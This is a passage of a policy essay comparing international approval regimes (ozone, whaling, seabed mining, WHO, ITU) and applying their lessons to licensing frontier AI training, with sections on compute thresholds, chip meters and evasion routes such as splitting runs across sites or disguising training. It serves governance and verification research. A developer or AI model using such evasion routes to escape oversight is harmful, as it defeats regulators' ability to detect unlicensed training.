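Choosing six years rather than a longer period raises the number of whales needed each year. If scientists take equal samples each year to measure a steady trend, a 12-year study needs only about an eighth as many whales per year as a six-year study to be equally precise. A shorter study can be right if the answer is urgent, but JARPA II had no end date.

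The gap between planned and actual catches also counted against Japan. Its lawyers said the smaller catches could still produce useful results. The Court reasoned that, if so, the targets had been larger than the research required.

Some of the dissenting judges thought the Court had gone too far in judging the details of a research programme and should have presumed that Japan was acting in good faith. Their worry is fair, because judges are not experts in sampling whales. But the Court had heard scientists from both sides, and even Japan's expert said that the explanations of the sample sizes had not always been clear. The condition that whaling be "for purposes of scientific research" would not limit a government that never had to explain its numbers.

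The Court ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II and issue no more for that programme. It did not ban research whaling.

### A smaller programme, then departure

Japan obeyed the order. It killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15 and used the time to design a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a 12-year limit, a smaller catch and more use of non-lethal methods. In 2015 an expert panel reviewed the plan for the Commission and concluded that Japan still had not shown a need to kill whales. Japan did some further analysis and issued the permits anyway. In October 2015 it also changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over living resources of the sea, so Australia could no longer bring the same kind of case.

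CITES, the wildlife treaty, had more success with a narrower question. Japan was also killing sei whales in the North Pacific for research, and CITES bans bringing that species ashore from international waters for mainly commercial purposes. Under CITES, other governments could judge whether the purpose was really scientific. In October 2018 the treaty's Standing Committee found that Japan was breaking the rule, and Japan agreed to stop landing the whales.

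In September 2018 Japan asked the Whaling Commission to allow commercial catches of abundant species again. It lost by 41 votes to 27. That December it announced it would leave the convention, and it left on 30 June 2019. Its ships began commercial whaling the next day, but only in Japan's own waters, and they have not hunted in the Antarctic since.

By leaving, Japan lost its right to research permits and its vote on the Commission, but it lost no supplies, customers or development money, because the convention has no trade limits or fund like the Montreal Protocol's. Australia and other opponents of whaling criticised the decision, but it also brought the end to Antarctic whaling that they had wanted.

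### Which differences mattered

Other governments could refuse a methyl bromide exemption but not a whaling permit. The tonnages suggest that this power to refuse only partly explains why the two records differ, since members cut the American requests by just 12% overall. If the United States had been free to exempt itself, it might have used somewhat more methyl bromide each year, but cheaper alternatives would still have reduced the demand.

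Expiry and the burden of proof seem to have mattered at least as much. An exemption for methyl bromide lapsed unless its holder could show again that it had no workable alternative, so every new alternative weakened the next application. Japan never had to make such a case to keep whaling. Its programme had been running for more than eight years when a court asked why it needed 850 minke whales, and Japan could not give a good reason.

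The main rival explanation is that cheap substitutes were available. This fits the ozone record well but not the whaling record, since whale meat had substitutes too. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s but only a few thousand tonnes a year in the 2010s, having largely switched to other meat. The government kept supporting whaling despite this decline.

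Strawberry growers wanted clean soil and had no particular attachment to methyl bromide, but Japan's government partly wanted the right to whale, which other meat could not replace. Governments also agreed on the purpose of the methyl bromide ban, while members of the Whaling Commission disagreed about whether the moratorium was a pause or a permanent end to commercial whaling. Such a disagreement would have strained any exemption procedure.

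Giving the International Whaling Commission a vote on research permits would probably not have produced a decline like the one under the Montreal Protocol. JARPA II would have lost the vote in 2005, and Japan might then have left the convention 14 years earlier than it did. Countries could also evade the rules, as the Soviet Union had done decades earlier by falsifying its catch reports. Collective approval could be strict under the Montreal Protocol because leaving would have cut a country off from its trading partners. A whaling country with its own ships and customers had much less to lose by leaving.

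## Why approval bodies rarely refuse

Japan's defeat at the Whaling Commission in 2018 was unusual, because international approval bodies seldom turn an applicant down outright. More often they ask questions, postpone the decision or grant a smaller amount, and some applicants give up before anyone has to decide. This table covers the seven regimes, with WHO's emergency listings on a separate line:

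| Body | Applications | Refusals | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | 32 to explore by January 2023, and at least two since | None | Questions and delay |
| ITU | Five requests for more time at the Radio Regulations Board's mid-2026 meeting | One | Deferral; for new frequencies, an unfavourable finding or a duty to give way |
| WHO prequalification | 26 for diagnostic tests in 2025; no comparable yearly totals for all products | Not in WHO's yearly figures | Questions, repairs and withdrawals |
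| WHO emergency listing of COVID-19 vaccines | 12 listed, 8 under review and 3 withdrawn by August 2023 | None | Applications stay open |
| Narcotics Control Board | Yearly estimates from each government | National authorities rule on each shipment | The Board may publish its own estimate |
| CITES | National authorities rule on each permit | National authorities rule on each permit | Other members may suspend trade later |
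| Montreal Protocol (methyl bromide) | More than 140 for 2005 alone | About 14% of the tonnage developed countries requested | A smaller amount |
| Whaling Commission | Research permits need no approval | It cannot refuse research permits, but it rejected commercial catches in 2018 | Scientific review and criticism |

The figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the bodies. The Seabed Authority's figure is the closest to a true refusal rate. Ardron and colleagues noted that the Authority had approved all 29 applications made by August 2017, and that its experts had never rejected a contractor's annual report.

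Health Policy Watch reports that WHO prequalification has listed an average of 47 medicines, 12 vaccines and 8 diagnostic tests a year since 2010, but does not give the number of applications over the same period. Both numbers are available for one small programme, in which a WHO expert panel reviewed ten tests for neglected tropical diseases in 2025 and WHO recommended eight of them for limited use.

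### When applicants screen themselves

An approval body's refusal rate leaves out the projects that nobody submits. Suppose companies are considering 100 projects, 40 of which would fail the body's standard. Each company applies only if it expects to pass, and these predictions are right 90% of the time for both passing and failing projects. If the body makes no mistakes, it receives 58 applications and refuses 4 of them, a refusal rate of about 7%.

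| | Would pass | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company applies | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Company stays away | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| All projects | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The body refuses 4 of 58 applications, or about 7%. But its standard also deterred the owners of 36 bad projects from applying, along with the owners of 6 good projects who were too pessimistic.

Now suppose that a second body approves everything, but companies still believe it applies the standard, so the same 58 apply. Outsiders would have to tell a refusal rate of 7% from one of 0%, which is difficult with few applications. The Seabed Authority has approved 24 exploration plans, leaving aside the pioneers. A strict body that refused 7% of applications on average would still have an 18% chance of approving 24 in a row.

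If companies find out that the second body approves everything, all 100 will apply and 40 bad projects will go ahead instead of 4, but the body's refusal rate will still be zero.

The refusal rate also depends on how well applicants can predict the result, even when the standard stays the same. If companies judge correctly only 70% of the time, 54 apply and the strict body refuses 12 of them, or 22%. If they are right half the time, it refuses 40%.

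WHO's experience fits this explanation. It listed few of the Ebola and Zika tests it received when it had no international standards for judging them. Applicants were also rushing, which probably made their data worse. Companies seeking ordinary prequalification can find out much more in advance. In 2025 WHO held 12 pre-application meetings with makers of medicines and 110 with makers of mosquito nets, insecticides and similar products.

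Self-screening explains less about why seabed applications are rarely refused. The application fee must put off some speculators. It was $250,000 in 2012, and India paid $500,000 in 2024, according to the consultancy Amritt. But Marawa, the company sponsored by Kiribati, won a contract and is still looking for a partner more than a decade later. A demanding test of applicants' finances and technical ability would probably have kept it out.

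A change in the mix of applicants can also change the refusal rate, even if the standard stays the same. Costa, Del Grosso and colleagues (2025) found that applications for medicines were more likely to get a negative recommendation if they came from drug companies, academics, or individuals outside scientific societies and non-governmental organisations.

A national regulator with a demanding standard can refuse far more often. Sacks and colleagues (2014) studied 302 new drug applications made to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved only half of them at the first attempt, although drug companies know its rules well and spend years on trials before applying. Self-screening evidently does not bring refusals close to zero when applicants cannot be sure how a regulator will judge their results.

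### Repair and delay

The FDA later approved 71 of the 151 drugs that had failed at the first attempt, which raised its approval rate to 74%. Its refusal rate was therefore 50% for first attempts and 26% for final results. A body that keeps a weak application open while the company improves it will record only the lower rate.

International bodies often seek repairs to an application instead of refusing it. WHO sends manufacturers questions, and the Seabed Authority's experts and the Radio Regulations Board both defer cases until they have better information. Repair has the most direct support of any explanation for rare refusals, because the bodies' own records show it.

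Sometimes, though, the applicant cannot fix the problem. For example, India applied in January 2024 to explore an area for seabed crusts, and the application stalled. The International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2024) reports that the whole area lay inside Sri Lanka's claim to an extended continental shelf, which a separate UN commission had yet to settle. The Authority's experts sent India questions in March, and Sri Lanka asked the Authority to hold the application back.

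In July the experts concluded that the Authority had no competence to consider the application until that process was over. A court without jurisdiction would normally dismiss the case, but the experts said they were "not in a position to consider" the application and set no deadline. Sri Lanka's claim had been pending since 2009, so India could wait a long time. Waiting may be fair in a boundary dispute, since India's plan was not necessarily at fault. But for India the practical effect is close to a refusal, though none is recorded.

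### Entitlement and voting rules

The Seabed Authority's experts must recommend any exploration plan that meets the criteria. Similarly, according to Rethink Priorities, WHO lists a product if it finds that the product meets its standards. Such rules stop officials from refusing a qualified applicant for political reasons, but officials can still refuse unqualified ones. The rules therefore lead to few refusals only if the criteria are easy to meet or applicants know how to meet them.

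The criteria for extending seabed contracts are easy to meet. The International Seabed Authority's experts considered eight requests in early 2026, and its Council granted six extensions that March, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session*. In July the experts recommended extensions for a German institute, a Chinese association and Nauru Ocean Resources because all three met the criteria, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026).

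The simpler explanation for this extension is that Nauru Ocean Resources was entitled to it, not that the Council feared losing a contractor whose sister company wants an American mining permit. The German and Chinese contractors got the same answer under the same criteria, and neither was at the centre of such a dispute.

Voting rules seem to matter less than one might expect. A recommended exploration plan goes ahead unless a large majority rejects it, whereas a methyl bromide exemption needs governments' agreement. The second rule makes refusal easier, yet governments still granted most of the methyl bromide that applicants requested. The voting rule also didn't decide the outcome of Japan's 2018 request for commercial whaling, which would have failed even under a simple majority.

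### Fees, favours and the fear of losing members

A body that charges for its work has a financial reason to approve applications. WHO can charge annual fees for a medicine only if it lists it, and over five years these make up about 80% of the basic fees for a fully assessed medicine. WHO also sets itself yearly targets for the number of products it lists.

These incentives do not seem to have had much effect. WHO missed its target for medicines in 2025, and it has removed products that could have kept earning annual fees. A better test may be possible, because WHO has so far charged nothing to assess mosquito nets and insecticides. If it published refusals for these products and for medicines, researchers could check whether it is more lenient where it earns fees. They would have to allow for other differences between the products. At the ITU, governments pay to have a filing processed,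 whatever the result, and the office has more filings than it can handle.

Governments might also approve each other's projects because they expect the same treatment in return. By the International Seabed Authority's count, twenty countries sponsor seabed contracts, and any of them may need the Council's approval for an extension. Such bargains are hard to prove or rule out because decisions by consensus leave no votes to analyse. But favours cannot fully explain why refusals are rare. WHO's assessors have no mining contracts or exemptions to protect, yet its August 2023 table lists no formal refusal of a COVID-19 vaccine. European governments also fought the American requests for methyl bromide while seeking exemptions of their own.

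There is better evidence that bodies are reluctant to refuse because they fear a powerful country will leave, but only in some regimes. Three months after losing the vote, Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention. The Radio Regulations Board has refused extra time to Norway and Australia, and neither has left the ITU. Leaving would not have protected their satellites from interference. A threat to leave is credible only if the country has a good alternative to membership, so a body whose members have none can refuse more freely.

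### Evidence that a standard is working

Refusals are weak evidence of how strict a body is, so researchers need other evidence. The most accessible is probably how much an applicant's plan changes between first submission and approval. The standard has had an effect if reviewers regularly make companies run a new study or drop a risky method, but not much of one if they ask only for missing signatures. Outsiders could check this only if bodies published both versions of the plan, or at least a list of the changes.

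Withdrawn applications are harder to interpret. Companies withdrew three COVID-19 vaccines from WHO's procedure. A company might withdraw because it expects to fail or because demand for its vaccine has collapsed. Withdrawals would be much more informative if approval bodies recorded each company's reason and the state of its data at the time.

Projects that companies never submit for approval leave almost no trace, but researchers could follow up the companies that attended WHO's advance meetings and never applied. They would also need to find out whether the unsubmitted projects went ahead elsewhere. If a company reads the Seabed Authority's rules and chooses an American permit instead, it has avoided the Authority's standard without making the seabed any safer.

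The most direct way to test whether a body is too lenient is to look for harm from the projects it approved. In the example of 100 projects, the lenient body approves the same 54 good projects as the strict one, plus 4 bad ones, and problems with those 4 will eventually appear if anyone is checking. But this test is slow, as the years of undetected forgery at GVK suggest. It is also of little use for activities that do limited damage anyway, such as early seabed exploration, which could have a clean record even under a very lax body.

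### Good compliance or easy demands?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. Governments appear to keep most of their treaty commitments, just as approval bodies appear to find most applications acceptable. In both cases, the high rate could mean that the rules work or that they require little.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assumed that governments generally tend to comply with treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials usually follow established rules because they have little time to reconsider each one. Chayes and Chayes argued that breaches often result from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control, rather than from a deliberate decision to cheat. The appropriate response is then usually money, technical help and discussion, not punishment.

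They did not claim to have measured compliance, and doubted that anyone could. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they saw no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance may be high because governments choose treaties they can easily keep. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts mistakes at concerts and finds that her orchestras make no more than those in a rival district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

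Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. Each is tempted to raise its own tariff again, and the other can retaliate by abandoning the deal for a time. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get larger.

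By this measure, approval of seabed exploration is shallow. A company that plans to survey with instruments and take small samples has to change little to satisfy the Authority. The Authority's experts could rightly approve every such plan, but that record would not show how they would treat a mine that damages a large area. The phase-out of methyl bromide went deeper because growers had to give up a chemical they relied on, although alternatives made the later cuts easier.

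Chayes and Chayes recognised that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. In a footnote they wrote that members of the whaling convention had fully obeyed its quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Compliance was also worse than they thought, because the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports.

The seven regimes offer evidence for both sides of the debate. Two cases favour Chayes and Chayes. Funding helped developing countries give up most uses of methyl bromide, while Somalia still lacks an adequate law after two decades of suspended wildlife trade. The GVK case supports the other side. Staff there copied heart traces for five years and could have stopped without technical help, but a laboratory that profits from forgery will continue unless it expects to lose more than it gains.

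This matters for how a body handles a weak application. Reviewers who treat every defect as an honest mistake will give a dishonest company the chance to submit a better forgery, but if they always assume bad faith, they will refuse applicants who could have met the standard with some help. To tell honest mistakes from bad faith, they need information beyond what the applicant gives them.

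## What each body can observe, and what could be observed of AI training

A licensing requirement constrains a company only if someone is likely to notice violations. Suppose an unlicensed project would earn $10 million and the penalty for getting caught is $50 million. The penalty deters the company only if the chance of detection is above 20%, because below that the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. A body that is unlikely to detect violations therefore needs very large penalties, but most international bodies can impose only small ones or none.

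Detection involves four separate questions: whether the activity is happening, who is doing it, on what scale, and whether it keeps to the approved terms. The table gives rough ratings of how well an outsider can answer each one without the operator's records, starting with the activity that is easiest to observe.

| Activity | Is it happening? | Who is doing it? | On what scale? | Within the terms? |
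|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio transmission | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Seabed mining | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Hardly |
| Whaling | Usually | Usually | Hardly | Hardly |
| Sealed shipments | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly | Hardly |
| Work in factories and laboratories | Sometimes | Sometimes | Hardly | Hardly |

Anyone with a receiver can measure a radio signal's frequency and strength, although governments may dispute who sent it. A mining ship has to stay over its site for long periods and unload in a port, but the damage happens kilometres below the surface. Whaling ships are visible too, but a large factory ship could process 100 humpbacks in a day, leaving little for an inspector to count. Officials at two borders can at least compare the papers for a sealed shipment. Factories and laboratories are the hardest to observe because the best evidence is usually in their own files, so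 WHO's inspectors had to visit laboratories to find false test data.

### The whales that Soviet fleets did not report

The Soviet Union signed the whaling convention in 1946 and began breaking its rules on a large scale in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. Their evidence includes formerly secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. These are the Antarctic figures for 1946–86:

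| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Every Soviet whaling fleet carried a national inspector, as the International Whaling Commission required. But according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, the ministry in charge of whaling paid both the inspectors and the whalers. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting production targets. In a 1967 report, one inspector wrote that his fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had strictly followed the rules. That fleet killed 132 right whales, a protected species, and the report lists a fine for only one of them.

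The crews recorded their catches accurately, but an inspector and a whaling engineer then deleted protected whales from the figures or replaced them with legal species. This probably explains why the fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. If a whale was slightly too short to be legal, the inspector and engineer might add half a metre or a metre to its length.

The false figures also led the Commission to make a bad rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reporting mostly males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

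Outsiders had many clues to the Soviet violations. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia collapsed in the early 1960s, and whaling stations there and in New Zealand had to close. Soviet fleets returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists asked by the Commission to assess whale numbers found the Soviet data so strange that they ignored most of it. Yet no government formally accused the Soviet Union at the Commission. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and other whaling countries feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from their agreements.

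Norway proposed international observers for whaling fleets in 1954, but they did not start work until 1972. The Soviet Union delayed the scheme, at one point by insisting that only people from communist countries could observe its fleets. Observers could have exposed its violations. According to a secret Soviet report from 1961, 60% of the whales its Antarctic fleets killed were taken in violation of the rules.

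Large-scale illegal whaling ended when the observers arrived. The fleets still had whales to catch before then, since they took more than twice their Antarctic quota in the 1971/72 season. But some cheating continued. The observers on Soviet ships came from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat, and some ignored violations. Officers also invited observers to their cabins for food and vodka while the crew brought illegal whales aboard.

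Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed the earlier deception at a conference in November 1993. Neither the observers nor outside measurements had exposed it. Soviet biologists then supplied the true figures, which some of them had secretly preserved. Dmitriy Tormosov alone had kept more than 57,000 records of individual whales. Outsiders had suspected cheating for decades but had no idea how many whales were missing.

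### The CFC-11 that nobody reported making

Independent measurement exposed a violation of the Montreal Protocol, which required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers once used this chemical mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the leaks should shrink every year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air samples from remote sites to check how much CFC-11 the world was emitting. The basic calculation takes the amount that natural processes destroy each year and subtracts the fall in the amount in the air. Suppose that natural processes destroy 95,000 tonnes a year. If the amount in the air falls by 45,000 tonnes, the world must have emitted 50,000. If it falls by only 25,000, emissions must have been 70,000.

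The actual decline in the concentration slowed by about half after 2012. From this, the team estimated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, although countries were reporting almost no production. Two other measurements helped to locate the source:

- The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres widened by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north.
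- At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall in step with other industrial gases each autumn. Wind records linked the polluted samples to eastern Asia.

The team also considered innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Leaks from old products could explain the rest only if those products had started to release CFC-11 about twice as fast, which seemed improbable. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

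In 2019 other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, using stations close enough to detect its emissions. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts the region's increase at about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 60% of the global rise, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Few parts of the world have stations that can locate emissions, so nobody knows where the rest came from. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, included better regional monitoring among the issues for the Protocol's 2025 meeting.

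China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the decline. Chipperfield's team expected the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally.

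The 2018 paper may not have caused the whole decline, because some of it may have begun before the discovery became public. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, found signs that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017–2018. They think that timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

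Air monitoring still took about five years to expose the new production. It gave only a rough idea of the scale and identified a region but no companies. China's inspectors found far too little production to explain the emissions. However, the scientists didn't need anyone's permission to sample the air, whereas whaling observers had to get aboard Soviet ships.

### How visible a training run is

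AI training needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and larger training runs need more of both, but it releases no distinctive gas that spreads around the world. Regulators usually measure the size of a run by the number of calculations it uses, called floating-point operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes treaty proposals that would start regulating at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations.

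These thresholds differ enormously in how visible the training would be. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100. A training run lasting 29 days would then need the following:

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Lowest treaty proposal | 1 | 1.4 kW |
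| 10²³ | Another treaty proposal | 100 | 140 kW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 10²⁶ | US order of 2023, since revoked | 100,000 | 140 MW |

Nobody could spot the smallest of these from outside, and the second would be easy to hide in an ordinary commercial building. A site that draws 140 megawatts needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and its buildings and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. Without access to company records, an international body could realistically look for unlicensed training only near the bottom of the table.

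### What exists and what does not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the methods that would help most in checking compliance with a treaty were also the least developed. The table covers the main methods of observation and chip registries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes these registries as part of a system for pausing dangerous training.

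| Method | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | In use | No independent technical check |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | In use for business purposes | Omit developers' own data centres |
| Power meters and infrared images | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Software that recognises training | Works with cooperative users | Untested against deliberate evasion |
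| Global chip registry | Proposed | Shows who has chips, not what they are doing |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | No working prototype | Years from widespread use |

The available methods work better for some of the four questions than for others. Satellite images and power data can show that a large data centre is running, and its owner is usually known. But the owner may be renting the chips to someone else, and only the cloud company may know the customer's name. Identity checks on large customers would help, although a customer could split its work between several cloud companies.

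Scale is harder to establish, because a chip count or power reading gives only an upper limit on the computation done. In 29 days, a site with 100,000 chips could complete one training run of 10²⁶ operations, complete ten runs of 10²⁵, or just answer users' questions. Researchers have built software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but a company could try to disguise its training as other work. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring alone would raise a false alarm.

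Outside observers can learn almost nothing about whether a training run keeps to its approved terms. If a developer had promised to leave out certain data or to stop for safety tests, breaking either promise would not noticeably change the run's total electricity use. An inspector would need the developer's logs or access to the model itself.

Meters on the chips could provide much better evidence of scale. H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, using about 0.5% of its transistors. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything the chip does, though nobody has established how much this would slow the chip. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be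 tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with them.

### What blurs the signal

A developer could spread a training run over several sites. Ten 14-megawatt sites could do the work of one 140-megawatt site if the connections between them were good enough, and each would attract less attention. If the sites belonged to different cloud companies, no single company's records would show the whole run.

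Improvements after the main training run cause a different problem. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run and 3 × 10²⁴ for further training, the total exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵, but the main run alone does not. Researchers disagree about whether to count the later work. They also disagree about whether to count the computation a model uses to answer questions, which a regulator cannot measure before people start using the model.

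More efficient algorithms are probably the most serious problem in the long run. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation, they need 100 chips instead of 10,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of ability to decide when to lower the threshold. This would keep capable models under the rule, but each reduction would also cover training runs that are harder to detect.

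When a developer keeps a strong model for internal use, outsiders lose another source of evidence, because they can't test the model for surprising capabilities that might point to unreported training. The training still consumes power, so a body that licenses training could in principle detect it, but one that licenses only releases might never learn that the model exists.

### Whether large runs are visible enough to license

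Supporters of licensing argue that computation is easier to control than data or algorithms because it depends on physical equipment from a concentrated supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues believe that credible mechanisms already exist, though they accept that some need more research. Ansari thinks the US order of 2023 showed that governments can run a reporting system based on computation, although nobody tested how well it would work against a company that lied.

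The supply chain may not stay so concentrated until meters on chips are widespread. Meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in 2026, they would have reached that point between about 2031 and 2034. By then, new manufacturers might be selling chips without meters, and many older chips would still be working. Al Ramiah and colleagues also think the opportunity is closing, possibly within a few years, but they treat this as a reason to start now.

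Large training runs are probably visible enough for licensing to work among governments that cooperate. Their regulators could compare developers' reports with cloud and power records, and ask about any large data centre whose use did not match the reports. If a government wanted to hide its training, outsiders could see the equipment and suspect that the reports were false, but they would have little idea of the true total, much like the scientists who studied Soviet whaling.

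Inspectors inside data centres could narrow this gap before chip meters are ready. The whaling case suggests that neither the developer nor its government should pay them, and that they should not come from a country that profits from the results. It also suggests protecting employees who report violations. Someone at the developer will usually know the truth, because developers need accurate records of their own training runs, as the Soviet fleets did of their catches.

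## What carries over to an international body for frontier AI

As of December 2026, no international body approves AI models or training runs. Developers follow national laws where these exist and otherwise their own policies. Governments have begun to discuss common rules, but GDN Online reported that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was not an attempt to write a treaty.

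### What governments have agreed so far

In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories want mandatory tests before companies deploy a model, with access for qualified outside evaluators. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to withhold consent.

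The Paris Call of 9 November goes into more detail but leaves power with national authorities. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut models down during training and internal use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth. CeSIA is right as far as approval is concerned, because the declaration gives nobody the power to refuse a developer anything.

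Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wants governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), but he leaves office at the end of December. The day after his call for a framework, he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers have to answer for them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). National regulators in all three fields approve products or plants in advance, but Guterres did not ask for the same power over AI.

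The United States and China have agreed on less. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before they met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

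### Proposals and the institutions they borrow from

Researchers have mostly looked to nuclear inspection, aviation and export controls for models, rather than the seven approval regimes. Ho and colleagues (2023) suggested a standard-setting organisation for advanced AI, modelled partly on the UN's civil aviation agency and the IAEA. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. They borrowed this approach from the aviation agency, its shipping counterpart and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Under their proposal, a national regulator would license developers, and the organisation would check the regulator.

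*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how approval could develop gradually. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need the regulator's consent, as they already do for rocket launches. An agency modelled on the IAEA would set common standards and monitor compliance. A chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop countries outside the system from importing advanced chips.

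Two proposals from 2025 are stricter. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt all training above a threshold, using export controls, production quotas and chips that need a licence to keep working. Their precedents include the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a threshold, and could pause a developer's work if the risks were unacceptable. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited.

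Most of these researchers would have national governments issue the licences, as nearly all the approval regimes do. It is harder to explain why a powerful government would make its own companies wait for anyone's approval. Each of the five sources of leverage could give it a different reason to do so.

### Title to a shared resource

The Seabed Authority's power comes from an agreement that nobody owns the minerals. But developers train AI models on company-owned chips in data centres within national territory, so an international body would have no unclaimed resource to allocate unless governments created one.

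Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries with little computing power, Xinhua reported. A body that ran such a pool could require safety approval before anyone used it. But the rule would bind only people who needed the pool, and frontier developers have their own chips. This approach would also be harder to establish now because AI companies already have huge investments to defend. Governments agreed on common ownership of the seabed before anyone was mining it commercially.

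### When breaking the agreement pays

Satellite operators keep to their agreements because one that moves into another's slot ruins its own signal. A developer that trains a model without approval does not damage its own model, and may get ahead of a rival that waited. Suppose that two developers, A and B, have agreed to wait for approval before a large training run. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

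| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
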